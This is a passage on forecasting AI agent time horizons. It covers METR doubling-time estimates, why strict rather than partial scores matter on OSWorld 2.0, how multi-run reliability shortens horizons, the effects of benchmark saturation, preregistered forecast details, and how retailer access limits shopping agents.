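The growth rate of time horizons has transferred between domains better than their level. In 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about four months both for computer use and for recent models on software tasks, and the rough figure for computer use since then is 4.7 months. But a forecaster who assumed in 2025 that a two-hour software horizon meant a two-hour web horizon would have been wrong by a factor of 40 or more. Forecasters should measure the starting level again for each new kind of task, even if only with a few dozen tasks.

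That measurement needs strict scores if nobody will check the agent's work. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% on *OSWorld 2.0*. If that replaced its strict score in the logistic curve, with the same slope, the horizon would be about two hours instead of 16.5 minutes. At four months per doubling, the forecast date would be almost a year earlier, although the agent would still be failing four out of five tasks. Alexander made a similar mistake with his pictures in 2022.

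Forecasts for repeated use need a further adjustment. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. Making up that difference would take about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the faster rate. The reduction is smaller than the fourfold one expected if every task of a given length had the same constant hazard.

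Forecasts in either domain should give little weight to benchmarks near their maximum. If an agent improved enough to go from 83.5% to 95% on the original OSWorld, its score on *OSWorld 2.0* would rise from 20.6% to 49% on the same curve. Someone who followed only the old test would see a gain of 11.5 points and might conclude that progress was slowing, even though the share of long tasks completed had more than doubled. GenEval had the same weakness once the best image generators passed more than 90% of its short prompts.

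For the same reason, a forecaster should choose the next test before scores on the current one approach the maximum. Costa recommends that anyone publishing a dated forecast name the exact target, the benchmark version, the software around the model and the budget per run, and decide in advance how to test the method on past data. With those details, later readers can tell whether a missed date reflects slower progress or a changed test. Alexander and Vitor set the prompts, the number of pictures and a judge in advance, but there was still a dispute over whether Imagen's pictures matched the prompts.

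Access to shops needs a separate forecast because it depends on retailers' policies, which can change in a day. If agents reached 99% accuracy in August 2028 and could complete purchases at 60% of shops, a customer who sent one to a random shop would get the right product about 59% of the time. Doubling the agent's horizon again would raise that by less than half a percentage point, while access to another tenth of all shops would raise it by about ten points.
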